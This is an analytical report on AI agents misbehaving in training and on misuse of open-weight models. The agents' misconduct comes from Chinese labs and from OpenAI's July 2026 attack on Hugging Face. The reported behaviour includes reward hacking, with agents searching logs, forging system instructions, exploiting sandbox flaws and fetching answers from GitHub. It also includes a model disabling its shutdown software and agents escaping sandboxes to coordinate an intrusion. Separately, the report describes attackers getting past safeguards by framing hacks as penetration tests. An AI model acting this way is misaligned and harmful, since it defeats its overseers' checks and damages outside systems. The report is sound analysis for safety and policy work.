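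Within their sandboxes, agents searched the platform's own files and logs for any answers left there. Some tried to forge user requests to the internal service that runs commands. (Colville calls these forged "official system instructions", which sounds more serious than Huang and colleagues' description.) Others tried to replace a basic system program to get past checks or insert commands into later sessions.

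DeepSeek then restricted the files and communication channels that agents could use. One agent tried to get around the new limits by swapping the contents of a protected file and another file. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

Agents also looked for answers outside their sandboxes. They scanned for services they could reach, and they used a service that supplies software packages to fetch code from GitHub, a website where programmers share software. They also installed newer versions of programs that already contained the feature they were supposed to write. An agent could pass the final test this way without solving the task, so Huang and colleagues warn that checking the finished work isn't enough.

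Other damage was accidental. One agent searched every file on its system for a piece of text and came across a file that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another was practising attacks on a separate target machine but ran the commands in its own sandbox, which also crashed the kernel. A third ran a command that prints endlessly, and the output took up tens of gigabytes of storage.

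DeepSeek now limits which files and internal channels each sandbox can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights there. It also gives each sandbox a list of permitted network destinations and blocks all others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these measures solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

DeepSeek's report on the model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), adds that agents "frequently" attempted reward hacking or accidentally crashed their environments during training. Some agents deleted essential programs or the whole file system. DeepSeek now counts a crash as a failed attempt and sends a warning signal to the training system, so that agents learn to avoid crashes. V4.1 Flash also sometimes disabled its shutdown software in Fangcun AI's tests.

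Some of DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws, including one in AppArmor, the software DeepSeek uses to confine them. This makes it harder to accept Colville's conclusion that no Chinese laboratory has described an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox. A sandbox with a known, unpatched flaw is arguably not properly secured, and DeepSeek doesn't report that any agent damaged an outsider's systems. But few systems have every patch installed, so limiting the conclusion to properly secured sandboxes excludes many of the situations in which an escape is most likely.

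DeepSeek's DSec paper is mostly about running sandboxes cheaply and reliably. It includes the possibility that agents are "untrustworthy" among seven working assumptions for the engineers who design the platform, alongside agents' need for many sandboxes at short notice. DeepSeek evidently takes the problem seriously, but Thorbecke, writing in The Korea Times, overstates the paper's emphasis by presenting it as a blunt warning from Liang and his colleagues.

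### Similar reports from Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai

While Moonshot was training Kimi K3, agents caused sandboxes to freeze and kernels to crash, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary of the company's technical report. Colville quotes the report itself, *Kimi K3* (2026), published on 27 July, as explaining that more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

These sandboxes were containers, which keep programs apart but share one kernel, so an agent that crashes the kernel can bring down every other container on the machine. Moonshot therefore moved its agents to small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so that a crash in one should leave the others running. It created more than 51 million of these virtual machines for training and testing.

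Virtual machines provide stronger isolation than containers, but DeepSeek can fit only 800 of them on one server, compared with up to 3,200 containers. Moving everything to virtual machines could therefore require four times as many servers. DeepSeek uses containers for most programming tasks and virtual machines for work that needs stronger isolation, such as security exercises.

In October, Xiaomi, best known for its phones, described several cases of reward hacking in its paper *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In one, an agent had to repair a fault in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing software. It wrote that it should check whether there was "a more recent fix", installed a newer version of pytest and read the code. In another case, the agent downloaded a corrected file from the project's website. A human programmer might sensibly do the same, but it counted as cheating here because the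 exercise was meant to teach the model to find the repair itself.

Xiaomi removed traces of the answers from the sandboxes and cut off access to the published repairs. It then had a separate "hack agent" look for ways to cheat. The agent found many that nobody had seen during training, and Xiaomi repeated the search and clean-up until the agent found no more. Throughout training, Xiaomi also checked records of agents' actions and gave no reward for confirmed cheating.

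Confirmed cases of cheating stayed below 2% of attempts in the final training run. Each step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2% would mean almost 500 cases per step. The confirmed rate also leaves out any cheating that Xiaomi's checks missed.

According to Colville, Z.ai has reported that its agents used the network access in their sandboxes to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub. In late September, researchers at Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, compared how often different companies' models tried to leave a sandbox in search of answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried most often, ahead of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers didn't measure whether any attempt succeeded. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so its admission about Qwen3.8 is more convincing than its ranking of competitors' models.

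Other companies have published less. MiniMax has written about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not about whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes. Moonshot has described its agents' crashes but hasn't mentioned any tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox.

### How reward hacking explains the pattern

In Xiaomi's training method, the model makes 16 attempts at each task. An attempt that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 and one that fails gets 0. Leaving aside later adjustments for quality and length, the training signal for an attempt is

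signal = its reward − the average reward of the 16 attempts

The signal makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that, of 16 attempts to repair a program, two succeed honestly, two copy a published repair and 12 fail. If nobody notices the copying, the average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. If the grader catches it and changes those two rewards to 0, the average falls to 2/16, or 0.125.

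| Attempts | Signal if copying goes unnoticed | Signal if the grader catches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 honest repairs | +0.75 | +0.875 |
| 2 copied repairs | +0.75 | −0.125 |
| 12 failures | −0.25 | −0.125 |

When the copying goes unnoticed, training encourages it as much as honest work. The effect is worse on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If 15 attempts fail and one succeeds by copying, the copied repair gets a strong training signal of about +0.94. Without the copying, all 16 attempts would have failed, and Xiaomi's system would have discarded the task because there was no success to learn from. This problem is likely to grow as developers give agents harder tasks.

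Cleaning up the sandboxes helps only with answers that developers accidentally left there. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team distinguishes these leaks from shortcuts that agents find themselves, such as changing the tests they have to pass. The team added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. Such a monitor can recognise only the patterns its designers thought of. Training may also favour cheating that the monitor misses, because it still earns the full reward.

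Reward hacking explains the log searches, the forged requests and the visits to GitHub. It also explains some of the damage, such as the file system that shut down when an agent tried to read a protected file. It doesn't explain crashes caused by simple mistakes, and it explains ROME's mining poorly, since mining didn't help ROME pass any test.

These accounts support the view that agents misbehave because of training methods that developers everywhere use. They give less support to the idea that Chinese companies can wait until their models catch up before worrying about misbehavior. Both DeepSeek and Xiaomi already train agents on tasks that involve real security flaws. An agent with those skills can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, including ways out of its sandbox.

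### The Kimi K3 sandbox case

In August 2026 Frontier Security, a US start-up, said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. A Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times published as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), described the sandbox as "from the British government's AI Security Institute". The newspaper's automated summary shortened this to an escape from a British government sandbox, which makes it sound as if a Chinese model had broken out of a government facility.

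Frontier Security ran the test, not the British government. The institute publishes free software for testing AI models, so Frontier Security was probably using a sandbox built with it.

The sandbox was also misconfigured, according to Colville. It let K3 reach selected websites, including GitHub, and K3 went straight to GitHub. K3 didn't try to break into any other organisation's systems, and nobody has reported any harm.

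Frontier Security's founder, Yaron Singer, blamed the model. He told Bloomberg that K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". By Colville's account, the sandbox was at least partly to blame. Moonshot and the British institute had not commented when Bloomberg published its report.

K3 could reach GitHub because of the sandbox's settings, and it probably went there because of how it was trained. Whether K3 disobeyed anyone depends on its instructions, which neither account describes. If Frontier Security had told it not to use outside sources, the case would resemble those at DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If not, K3 just used a website it could reach.

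In either case, opening a permitted website takes no hacking skill, so the episode doesn't support Singer's claim that K3 is a very good hacking model. The British and American government tests in July are much better evidence for that claim and for Singer's complaint about guardrails.

### The US incidents of mid-2026

The American incidents had much in common with the Chinese ones in how agents escaped their sandboxes or tried to, but the known consequences were far worse because agents broke into other organisations' systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. The agents had first escaped their sandbox through an internal service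 for installing software packages, which had internet access. DeepSeek's agents used a similar service to fetch code from GitHub, but DeepSeek doesn't report that they attacked anyone with it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had left testing environments and hacked outside systems, The Straits Times reported.

### What companies must report

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures of 2025 require that serious incidents be reported to the authorities, but do not require public disclosure. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, and Colville notes that the Trump administration largely leaves AI companies to regulate themselves.

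On paper, Chinese officials should hear about a serious incident even if the company would prefer to keep it quiet. American officials have no such general guarantee. This is an advantage of China's approach if the aim is a quick government response. It does little for users, foreign governments or researchers, who could learn from the incident only if someone passed the information on. The new US–China channel for AI incidents might help the American government, but not necessarily the public.

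The measures are about cybersecurity, so they may not cover every serious failure of an AI system. An agent that broke into a bank's systems would clearly have caused a cybersecurity incident. It is less clear whether a company would have to report an agent that mined cryptocurrency on the company's own servers or crashed a machine used for training. The company could treat either as an internal engineering problem, and would usually have good reason to. Most of the Chinese cases described here are of this kind.

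China also regulates how companies and researchers disclose software flaws. Z.ai had posted a ledger of flaws found by GLM-5.3 on its website, and said that it listed only flaws that were already public. The company later removed the ledger and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a company that wants to be open can disclose only what the government allows.

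That is a plausible reading, although Colville doesn't cite an order to remove the ledger, and Z.ai may have acted out of caution. It makes sense to keep an unrepaired flaw secret because criminals could use it. That reason doesn't apply to flaws that are already public, so the removal is harder to justify on safety grounds.

The ledger listed weaknesses in other people's software, not incidents involving Z.ai's agents. But it helped outsiders judge what GLM-5.3 could do and check Z.ai's claim that the model had found nearly 2,500 flaws. The flaws may still appear in state databases, but outsiders would find it difficult to check the claim unless those databases also recorded which model found each one.

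### Whether a grave incident could stay hidden

Colville asks whether a Chinese laboratory would tell the public if its agents did something like the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed that attack publicly before OpenAI published its own account. Colville argues that disclosure by either the victim or the developer is less reliable in China, because both would report to the authorities and neither would have to tell anyone else. Whether the laboratory would tell the public probably depends on whose systems its agents damaged.

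An incident that damaged only the developer's own systems could remain secret in either country. The public knows about the incidents involving ROME and DeepSeek's agents only because the developers chose to write about them. Several Chinese companies have volunteered embarrassing details, which counts against the idea that they hide everything. But they had mostly contained the problems they described, and their papers also advertise their engineering. They would have much less reason to disclose an incident they had failed to contain.

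An incident that harmed another Chinese organisation would probably be the easiest to hide from foreigners. Officials could know all about it and not announce it, and Colville points to a well-documented decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping. Rumours might still spread on social media, as complaints about OpenClaw did, but outsiders would have trouble checking them.

An attack on a foreign company would be much harder to conceal. The victim could announce it without asking anyone in China, as the security company Wiz did when it found DeepSeek's open database in 2025. However, the victim might not realise the intruder was an AI agent. Even if it recognised a Chinese open-weight model, that wouldn't prove the model's developer was responsible, because anyone can download the weights and run an agent. Colville's concern therefore applies more strongly to incidents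 inside China than to those that cross its borders.

The same distinction affects how much an absence of reports can show. Let q be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a grave incident has happened. Let d be the probability that the public would have heard about it if it had. If there are no reports, the probability that an incident has happened is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose q is 20%. If the public would hear about 90% of such incidents, the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 2%. If the public would hear about 30%, the probability falls only to 15%. These figures are only illustrations, but the first case is more like an attack on a foreign company and the second more like an incident inside China. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no Chinese developer's agents have carried out a large attack abroad like the one on Hugging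 Face, but weak evidence about what has happened on Chinese companies' own systems.

It is also weak evidence about the near future. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind in hacking, they would match the US models available that month sometime between November 2026 and February 2027. Matching OpenAI's agents could take longer, because companies often test models they haven't released. So even if Chinese agents are just as prone to this kind of behaviour, they may have had little or no time to cause a comparable incident by early December.

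## Misuse of open-weight models and the dispute over releasing them

In the incidents at Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, agents exceeded their limits without anyone telling them to. In 2026 security companies and the FBI also documented many attacks in which hackers used Chinese models, most often DeepSeek's, to break into computer systems. The attacks are good evidence that DeepSeek's models have weak safeguards. It is less clear that publishing the weights made the attacks possible, because at least one attacker used DeepSeek's own online service.

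### How open weights weaken safeguards

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run filters outside the model, watch for misuse, and close accounts. Only the trained refusals come with downloaded weights, and users can remove them. A developer trains refusals by showing the model many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusting the weights until it refuses. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples that reward answering instead. This takes far less data and computing power than building a model, because the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change.

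| Safeguard | Closed model | Open model run by a hosting company | Downloaded open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Users can only try to get round them | Users can only try to get round them | Users can train them away |
| Filters | The developer runs them | The host may add them | None unless the user adds them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can do both | The host can do both | Nobody can do either |
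| Repairs after release | Reach every user | Reach the host's customers | Old copies stay as they were |

Chinese scholars recognise that once people have modified an open-weight model's files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files went. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this problem in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court.

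### The Vapor Panda campaign

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes the most prominent case of misuse. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group that it links to China. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. According to Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool to compromise 140 sensitive targets* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, and 19 US-based organisations in sectors such as defence and semiconductors.

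Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that its developer said was meant for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. A person sets a goal, such as getting into a ministry's email, and ARTEX passes it to a language model. A main agent divides the work among planning agents and worker agents, which run commands and record what they learn in a shared graph. When one route fails, they try another. The group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Transcripts show a human operator stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

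The number of victims is uncertain, but it is probably more than nine and may be fewer than 140. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside the systems of nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. The figure of 140 in Kapko's headline comes from CrowdStrike's statement that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or, it judged with moderate confidence, showed signs of a successful intrusion.

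ARTEX's developer removed the original code from GitHub on 8 October because criminals were abusing it. Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days later. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still circulating in November, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX is ordinary software, but published model weights would be just as hard to withdraw.

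### What DeepSeek contributed

ARTEX mainly made the attackers faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human attackers at a keyboard typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, and that attackers with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Break-ins would not rise in proportion, because the agents work largely by trial and error. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that this trial and error generates hundreds of log entries and that ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, which should make it easier to detect.

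The agents also worked on websites, cloud services, email and internal networks in parallel. CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, thinks this lets one operator use a wider range of techniques against more targets than would be feasible by hand.

An attack on a Greek government body shows how the operator and the agent divided the work. The operator supplied a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, which contained authentication keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mailboxes. In one user's sent mail it found settings for the body's private network, which it combined with another key supplied by the operator, who said it came from a 2024 leak.

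A skilled hacker could have done all of this without AI. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and had not seen it use AI tools before. Without a language model, the group would probably have attacked some of the same organisations, but fewer of them and more slowly.

It could also have used a different model, since ARTEX also works with Claude and OpenAI's models. CrowdStrike has described four other campaigns between May and August 2026 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and got past the safeguards. One of the attackers, a hacker in Indonesia with limited skills, broke into several government domains, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*.

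Still, attackers seem to prefer Chinese models. The FBI says these are the most common models on the ARTEX installations attackers control, and that DeepSeek's Flash models lead because they are capable, fairly cheap and have no observable guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Price matters because agents process so much text. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single Vapor Panda intrusion, which would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens and $7,000 at $5 per million. At the higher price, 200 attacks of that size would cost $1.4 million.

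The FBI's remark about guardrails also suggests that attackers did not need to train away DeepSeek's refusals, because they could describe an attack as a security test and use the unmodified model. Better refusal training would at least have required an extra step, such as finding a jailbreak or altering the weights.

CrowdStrike's findings also do not show where Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek. The group may have used its own machines to save money, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. In that case, DeepSeek could not have seen or stopped the attacks. If the group used DeepSeek's online service, the company could have noticed thousands of attack commands and closed the account, and the attacks would be better evidence about DeepSeek's monitoring than about open weights.

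### Other cases of misuse

In one case, investigators know how the attacker reached DeepSeek. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who connected an agent directly to DeepSeek's online service. The agent accidentally put the hacker's entire working folder on the internet, including passwords for AI services and records of the attacks.

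In a session from May 2026, the agent chose a known flaw in the program Langflow, downloaded attack code and found 84 possible targets. Only one was running a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared other flaws and switched to n8n, a more popular program with 25,209 installations in China. It checked about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a public form, and theirs required a login. The agent didn't break into any systems, but the hacker, attacking manually, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

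Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attacks are workable and that these narrowly failed. The targets' settings did stop them, but the hacker had more success by hand, which suggests that in May the agent was still mainly useful for finding targets. OpenAI's models refused some requests that OpenAI believes came from the same campaign, and the company disabled an account it linked to the hacker. DeepSeek could have done the same, since the hacker was using its service.

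Attackers had more success with newer models in the autumn. In late September and early October, a thief probably based in China stole data from several South Korean financial firms using ARTEX, which ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The thief also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that might buy the data. Two banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

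The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. The timing suggests AI helped, but the groups may also have had more staff or new orders. As of August, TeamT5 had recorded no attack involving Kimi K3, which the firm thought was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

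Criminals can also avoid the cost by stealing access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal keys to AI services, then using those keys to pay for the search for more. Criminals who do this don't need open weights, but they lose access if a key's owner cancels it, which can't happen with a downloaded model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

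All these cases involve computer crime or espionage. The evidence that open models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon comes from tests and is much weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models, but didn't check whether the answers were right. Even a correct answer doesn't provide materials, equipment or laboratory skill.

The absence of known cases is less reassuring for biology than it would be for hacking. A cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's computers, and security companies are paid to look for them. When someone asks a downloaded model about a pathogen, the developer has no record of it, and others may notice nothing until much later. Concern about biological misuse is reasonable because the possible harm is so large, but it is based on what models might soon be able to do, not on known misuse.

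### GLM-5.2 and the case for openness

The same lack of restrictions can help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test (Fortune, 2026), leaving Hugging Face with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Its security team first sent the records to leading models through commercial services. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

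Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen passwords in it, on the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had also encrypted many of their commands. The company used open models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of them, according to the technical report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

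Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but others have had the same problem. A security specialist at Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate work on attack code. That model is closed but has looser safeguards, so defenders don't always need open weights. US developers could also approve trusted security teams in advance and give them fewer restrictions, as OpenAI does with one version of GPT-6 Sol. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

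Approved access would not help everyone, though. A small company may not think of applying until it is under attack, and Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese-controlled companies. An organisation with secret data may be unable to send it to any outside service. Open weights solve these problems and let outsiders test a model independently, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face needed a model that read logs well and ran on its own machines, not the most capable model. A rule that stopped only the release of the most dangerous models would therefore still have left it with a suitable one. The case supports having good open models available, but it doesn't show that companies should release every model they make.

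### What might lead Beijing to stop open releases

In August 2026, before the ARTEX attacks became public, Webster considered what might persuade Chinese officials to block the release of weights. Webster thinks the trigger is unlikely to be concern that dissidents could use an open model to threaten Communist Party rule, though this is a common suggestion. Anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor users, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not it used AI.

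Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible reason. China's reputation could also suffer if a Chinese model contributed to a disaster, and Webster recalls the recriminations over Covid-19. But China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, and the US government has access to stronger models. Webster also stresses that a model needs a capable user. Anthropic found old software flaws with Mythos partly because it had expert staff and enormous computing power. A new open model would most help attackers who have the skill, money and motive to attack China and lack only a better model, and Webster isn't sure any exist.

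The ARTEX attacks weaken this argument because the tool supplies some of the skill. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. The hacker in Zhuhai used a Chinese model against Chinese systems, although the attacks failed. Most known victims in 2026 were abroad. If Vapor Panda works for the Chinese state, as Kapko reports, part of the state benefits from cheap models with few guardrails. That could make officials slower to act, but nobody has shown that it affects their decisions.

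A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might alarm Chinese leaders more. Even then, Webster points out, they could continue to allow open releases but require developers to keep key information out of the training data or teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

Beijing might also act on a warning from the United States. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Webster cites, thinks a major incident could well lead officials to stop the most advanced open releases. The attack on Hugging Face evidently wasn't enough to make them do so. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days later. Officials may have reasoned that K3 was much weaker at hacking than OpenAI's models, a view the British and American tests support.

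### The tiered-release proposal

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, think Beijing is already moving towards limits on releasing models. They expect a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

At the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled circle. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of banned releases, covering any model whose published weights could help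 someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems.

By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining tiers to the public. The Ministry of Commerce had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. These meetings are better evidence of the government's intentions than the scholars' proposals, and the ministry's draft export ban in October also suggests that the government is considering limits. But Cheung and Wang acknowledge that tiers were not yet in legislation. The Wire China also says limits may now be necessary, although open models have suited Beijing until now.

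This reading is compatible with Webster's view that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't settled the balance. Tiers would be one way to settle it. The main difference is that Webster looks for an event that would change officials' minds, whereas Cheung and Wang see officials building a system before any disaster.

Both accounts also explain that a complete ban is unlikely because open weights let Chinese banks, ministries and the military run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that open release changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to run the biggest models at a threatening scale and the United States has better ones. Z.ai benefits from open release, however, and the engineer's argument applies only to the largest models and to threats against China.

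In the attacks of 2026, hackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models over Kimi K3. If regulators sort models into tiers by overall capability, they might review K3 closely but require only a simple filing for the Flash models. Tiers could still prevent a future disaster with a much more capable model, but they would do little about current misuse unless cheaper models also had to meet a safeguard standard. Keeping sensitive models in China would also require control over every copy, because the weights could not be recalled after a single leak.

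### What would have to happen within the lag

The lag behind US models gives Beijing useful warning only if news of a danger arrives, and officials or developers act on it, before a Chinese company releases a model with the same ability. If the lag is L, the condition is

time to discover + time to inform + time to respond < L

The autumn's attacks give a rough idea of how long discovery and disclosure can take. Attackers were using ARTEX by late August. CrowdStrike described the South Korean thefts about six weeks later, on 7 October, and the FBI issued its alert after about 11 weeks, on 13 November. If news of a dangerous ability took as long to emerge, a four-month lag (about 17 weeks) would leave six to 11 weeks to respond. Hugging Face published its account a week after the intrusion began, but it didn't yet know which model was responsible.

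Whether six weeks is enough depends on the response. Beijing could probably tell a company within days to hold back a model's weights, since it is already in contact with the main developers. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model takes longer. If the model has finished training by the time the warning arrives, the developer may have to retrain it, or delay the release and lose customers.

Fixing the systems that attackers might target takes the longest. The Greek government body apparently hadn't changed its keys in four years. Patched versions of n8n were available when the agent in Unit 42's case searched for targets, but it still found three installations with known flaws. AI can help defenders find weaknesses faster, but somebody still has to install the fixes. A lag of four to seven months could give well-run companies and ministries time to protect their most important systems,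 but many others would still be exposed.

Beijing may also get less warning from the leading US models than it expects, because they are closed. If a US model could give serious help with a biological weapon, but its developer's filters blocked nearly every attempt at such misuse, no one would see an incident. A Chinese model could reach the same ability six months later, and the first real misuse might come after its weights were public. To act before the release, Chinese officials would have had to rely on the US company's test results, which may leave out the most important details because publishing them would be dangerous.

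However, defenders may get some extra time because the best open models are expensive to run. If TeamT5 is right that cost kept hackers away from Kimi K3, there is a second delay, of unknown length, between the release of a new ability and when ordinary criminals can afford it. This delay gives little protection against governments and other well-funded groups, which can pay for the hardware as soon as the weights are available.

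## What Chinese rules require of developers of the most capable models

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes their review. But no binding Chinese rule now in force requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous hacking skills, help with weapons or loss of control. Official documents describe all of these dangers, some in detail, but these documents are either drafts or guidance that companies can ignore without penalty.

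### Which rules are binding

Companies can be penalized for breaking laws and regulations. They must also follow mandatory national standards (codes beginning with GB), but can in principle disregard recommended ones (GB/T). In practice, officials may use a recommended standard to decide whether a company has complied with a binding regulation. Policies and frameworks mostly indicate what officials want and what later rules may contain.

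| Document | Force | Who should do what | Penalty or status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding regulation | Companies offering generative AI to the public assess its security and register it | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| Rules on AI companions | Binding regulation | Providers protect minors and step in when a user is in crisis | In force since 15 July 2026 |
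| AI ethics review measures | Binding regulation | Universities, institutes and companies review projects before starting them | Final text issued 2 April 2026 |
| Labelling standard, GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory standard | Services label AI-generated content | In force since September 2025 |
| Agent-safety standard | Mandatory once issued | Agent developers; details not settled | In drafting as of September 2026 |
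| Content standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | Providers check training data and answers | No penalty of its own, but it matters for registration |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Government policy | Developers get better at detecting and stopping bad behaviour | Hard to enforce |
| Export-control catalogue | Draft | Exporters stop or license certain AI technologies | Consultation closed 15 November 2026 |
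| Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Everyone in the industry follows its recommendations | None |

The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI, but it created no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China.

### The test before launch

The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC, the internet regulator, if its service is offered to the public in mainland China and could influence opinion or mobilise people. A general-purpose chatbot is almost certainly such a service. Companies probably fear a delayed launch more than a fine, since a rival can win their users in the meantime.

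These duties apply to services rather than models, and the Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model that was very good at breaking into networks and use it internally without having to register it. A company that published the weights on a foreign website and ran no service in China could argue that it was exempt too. The large developers do run services in China, so most of their main models go through some kind of review, but the exemption covers development before public release, which is when ROME and DeepSeek's agents misbehaved.

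For the assessment, companies rely on the national standard for generative AI services, whose final version took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets these pass marks:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of questions that it ought to answer.
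- At least 90% of its answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.

The standard defines "acceptable" through a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the country's image, or spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others concern commercial misconduct, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The refusal questions need to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups. These include promoting terrorism, but helping someone grow a pathogen or exploit a software flaw is not a category of its own.

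The pass marks also suit offensive content better than dangerous knowledge. A model that answers 15 of 300 questions wrongly still passes. Fifteen offensive remarks about a province would do little harm, but a single complete answer about a nerve agent could be disastrous. Likewise, 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000 training items may barely affect a model's tone, but a few specialist papers might be enough to teach it a dangerous technique.

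Two other binding regulations from April 2026 show what officials have focused on. The rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14 (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). Regulators dropped a proposal that a human should take over the conversation when a user is at serious risk, and instead ask for "necessary intervention measures".

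The other regulation, on ethics reviews, may matter more for frontier models because it applies before a project begins. The industry ministry and nine other institutions require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees. The draft limited this requirement to cases "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that phrase. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. If officials treated the training of a hacking-capable agent as high-risk, that second review would be close to what the critics want. But the details depend on standards that CAICT and another state institute still had to write, and a committee could easily focus on privacy and bias.

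### What changed in the Governance Framework

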